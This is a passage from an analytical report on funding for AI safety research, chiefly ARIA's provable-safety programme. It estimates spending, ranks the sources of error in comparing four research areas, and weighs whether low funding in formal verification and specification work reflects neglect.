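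The accounts also show that ARIA's spending is uneven. By the end of March 2026, the programme had run for half of its planned three and a half years, but ARIA had spent only £16.9 million on the whole research area, or 29% of the programme's £59 million budget. To use the full budget by the end of 2027, it would have to spend another £42 million in 21 months, an average of £24 million ($32 million) a year. The amount left to spend could be higher because the £16.9 million probably includes small grants outside the programme.

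Some of the increase appears in later records. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists increases of £11.8 million between April and June to existing agreements with Hash, Galois, Ink & Switch and two Topos organisations, one British and one American. Hash runs the programme's pharmaceutical pilot, and Galois and Topos do the kind of work the programme funds, but the list does not name the programme behind each increase.

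If all £11.8 million was for tooling, ARIA had assigned about two thirds of the £18 million it moved from machine learning to tooling. That would slightly support the higher reading of ARIA's budget, since a firm limit of £59 million appeared to leave at most £9.5 million for extra tooling. However, part of the money may have extended Hash's pilot instead, and some of the sums include value-added tax.

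The list also includes an expected £10 million call shared by Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust. An analyst who looked up each programme separately could count that money twice. ARIA warns that such entries are not commitments and gives no split between the two programmes, so the table leaves the £10 million out.

### The errors, from largest to smallest

Differing definitions are the biggest obstacle to comparing the four areas. Provable safety receives between $15 million and $42 million a year, depending on whether the total includes verified software and tools for mathematicians. The total for scalable oversight falls from $39 million to $4 million if AI control is excluded.

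The definition of safety staff changes the estimate even more. Counting only half of the 373 people that Glass.ai found at four companies gives $112 million a year. Counting all of them, plus the more than 500 people who train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, gives at least $514 million. Both figures assume roughly the same pay per person, so the $400 million difference comes almost entirely from whose work counts as safety research.

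**Unpublished company spending** could cause an error about as large in dollars. Even with an agreed definition, the total would be $672 million instead of $214 million if Glass.ai missed a third of the staff and each person cost $1.2 million a year. Heavy use of computing would raise the total further. This error ranks second because it mainly affects interpretability and oversight, while definitions affect all four areas and every kind of funder. It would also be easier to fix, since three or four companies could remove most of it by publishing their safety budgets.

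**Grants with several purposes** total over $100 million a year and are not included in the table. The British government's AI Security Institute accounts for about $80 million, assuming its 2025 settlement covers four years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round gave another $22 million to recipients that don't fit into just one area, and FAR.AI's main grant averages nearly $10 million a year.

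The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation, but assigning its whole budget to one research area would rank that area first under every rule in the table. FAR.AI is also hard to classify. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, its published research alone covers interpretability, making AI systems robust against attack, and attacking them to find weaknesses.

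Counting **commitments not yet spent** as spending matters less because it mostly puts money in the wrong year. Using ARIA's $23 million average for the year to March 2025 would overstate its spending by about $20 million, but much of that difference should reverse by 2027. Across the whole agency, ARIA had research agreements worth £514 million in force at the end of March 2026, four times what it had spent on research that year.

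The effect of the counting rules also depends on timing. ARIA's cybersecurity projects started no earlier than September 2026, so excluding them would not change the 2025–26 accounts. The table shows a cost for them in that year only because it spreads the budget evenly. Spending figures are also inexact because ARIA estimates the cost of work that recipients have done but not yet billed, partly with a model based on how earlier projects progressed. At the end of March 2026, it owed an estimated £28.7 million for such work across all its programmes.

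**Regranting** is the smallest of the five, inflating the 2024 tally by about 4%, or roughly $4 million. It can matter more for a small recipient. In June 2026, ARIA paid Atlas Computing £60,000 ($80,000) to sponsor an event or workshop, and adding the two organisations' spending counts that payment twice. The payment is less than half a per cent of ARIA's yearly average for provable safety but nearly a fifth of Atlas Computing's estimated annual budget.

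This order applies to comparing the four areas. In a study of a single year, unspent commitments could matter more than grants with several purposes, because Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 and recipients will spend much of it later.

### Does a small share mean neglect?

An area is neglected if it could use more money well but is not getting it. A small share of funding is some evidence of neglect, because the best projects in a thinly funded area may still lack support. But the share does not directly measure how many good projects are waiting for funding.

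An area that receives more money can also have more good projects without funding. For example, a small area might have five good projects and money for four, while a large area has 100 and money for 50. If every project costs the same, the large area receives 12.5 times as much money but has 50 good projects unfunded, compared with one in the small area. There appears to be no public count of good provable safety proposals that funders turned down.

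There is still a reasonable case that provable safety is neglected. According to the 2024 call for theory projects that began what is now Ammann's programme, very little research had gone into methods that give quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA is still the only large funder with a published budget for this work. None of the four large grants that Coefficient Giving describes in detail is explicitly for provable safety. On a strict count, the area received 0.5% of the AI money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.

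ARIA's interest in provable safety is weaker evidence than it seems. ARIA looks for research areas it considers underexplored, and its programmes are supposed to pursue results that would be unlikely without its help. Its choice shows that it judged the area neglected, but an agency with that mission will also fund some subjects that others had good reasons to avoid.

#### Whether enough people could use the money

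More money would achieve little if few people could do the work. According to Ammann's cybersecurity call, formal methods have been too slow, expensive and dependent on experts to be widely used. Ammann's programme page says a strong cybersecurity team would probably combine expertise in security engineering, formal methods and AI. The programme runs a website where applicants can look for partners with the skills they lack, which suggests that few groups have all three.

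ARIA's experience so far suggests, on the contrary, that mathematicians and computer scientists will move into provable safety when someone pays them to. It has funded 22 theory projects, at least six more than it expected, and more cybersecurity projects than its call outlined. Many of the people it found come from established academic subjects. Ammann's list of theory projects includes researchers from Pisa, Tallinn and Cornell, and many of the titles concern category theory, logic or programming languages.

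The recent contract increases are harder to interpret. Hash's agreement grew from about £0.8 million to £6.5 million, and Galois's from £177,000 to £3.4 million. Both companies may have had good plans that needed more money, or ARIA may have found too few new teams and expanded existing agreements instead. A shortage of people therefore does not seem to have held the field back at its present size, but it could if funding doubled quickly.

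#### Whether funders expect lower returns

Funders may understand the approach well and still think other research will do more good. Open Philanthropy (2025) compared areas in this way, marking its favourites with a star and those held to a high bar with a dagger. It advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid the daggers and ideally pick a star. If formal verification had carried a dagger, its low funding would look like a deliberate decision.

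But the list omitted it and favoured areas that the evaluators knew well. The low funding could therefore be due to unfamiliarity as easily as to low expected returns, and it would be a sign of neglect only if unfamiliarity were the cause.

The clearest evidence of lower expected returns comes from within ARIA. When Dalrymple stopped the £18 million machine-learning award, he told ARIA that a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable than when the programme started. Because he was already committed to the approach, his judgement is more persuasive than an outsider's silence. But he wanted to spend the money on better tools for mathematical assurance, so he had not concluded that provable safety as a whole was a poor investment.

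#### Whether investors already supply the tools

Provable safety may also need less dedicated funding because investors, AI companies and Lean's donors pay for much of what it uses. Ammann cites growing investment in AI models that can do this work, and more datasets and benchmarks for testing them. An extra grant for general theorem proving would go to a field that already gets a lot of commercial money.

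This objection is convincing for proof tools but much less so for the statements the tools are meant to prove. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in a result depends more on its specification and assumptions, which people have to check carefully. When proofs are easy to produce, a mistake in the specification matters more, because a machine can quickly and correctly prove the wrong statement.

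Processor manuals, for example, often describe how instructions behave only in ordinary prose that runs to hundreds of pages, and two manufacturers may interpret the same passage differently. Before anyone can prove that a program runs safely on such a processor, someone has to turn the prose into exact definitions, and a better theorem prover does not resolve the ambiguities in it.

Chip makers and software companies have commercial reasons to pay for some of those definitions. They have less reason to pay for a public model of a power grid or a hospital, especially if competitors could use it. The case that provable safety is neglected is therefore strongest for specifications and models of the physical world. ARIA dropped the £8.4 million second phase of its industrial pilots, which would have paid for more of this work, and no charity or company appears to have replaced that money.
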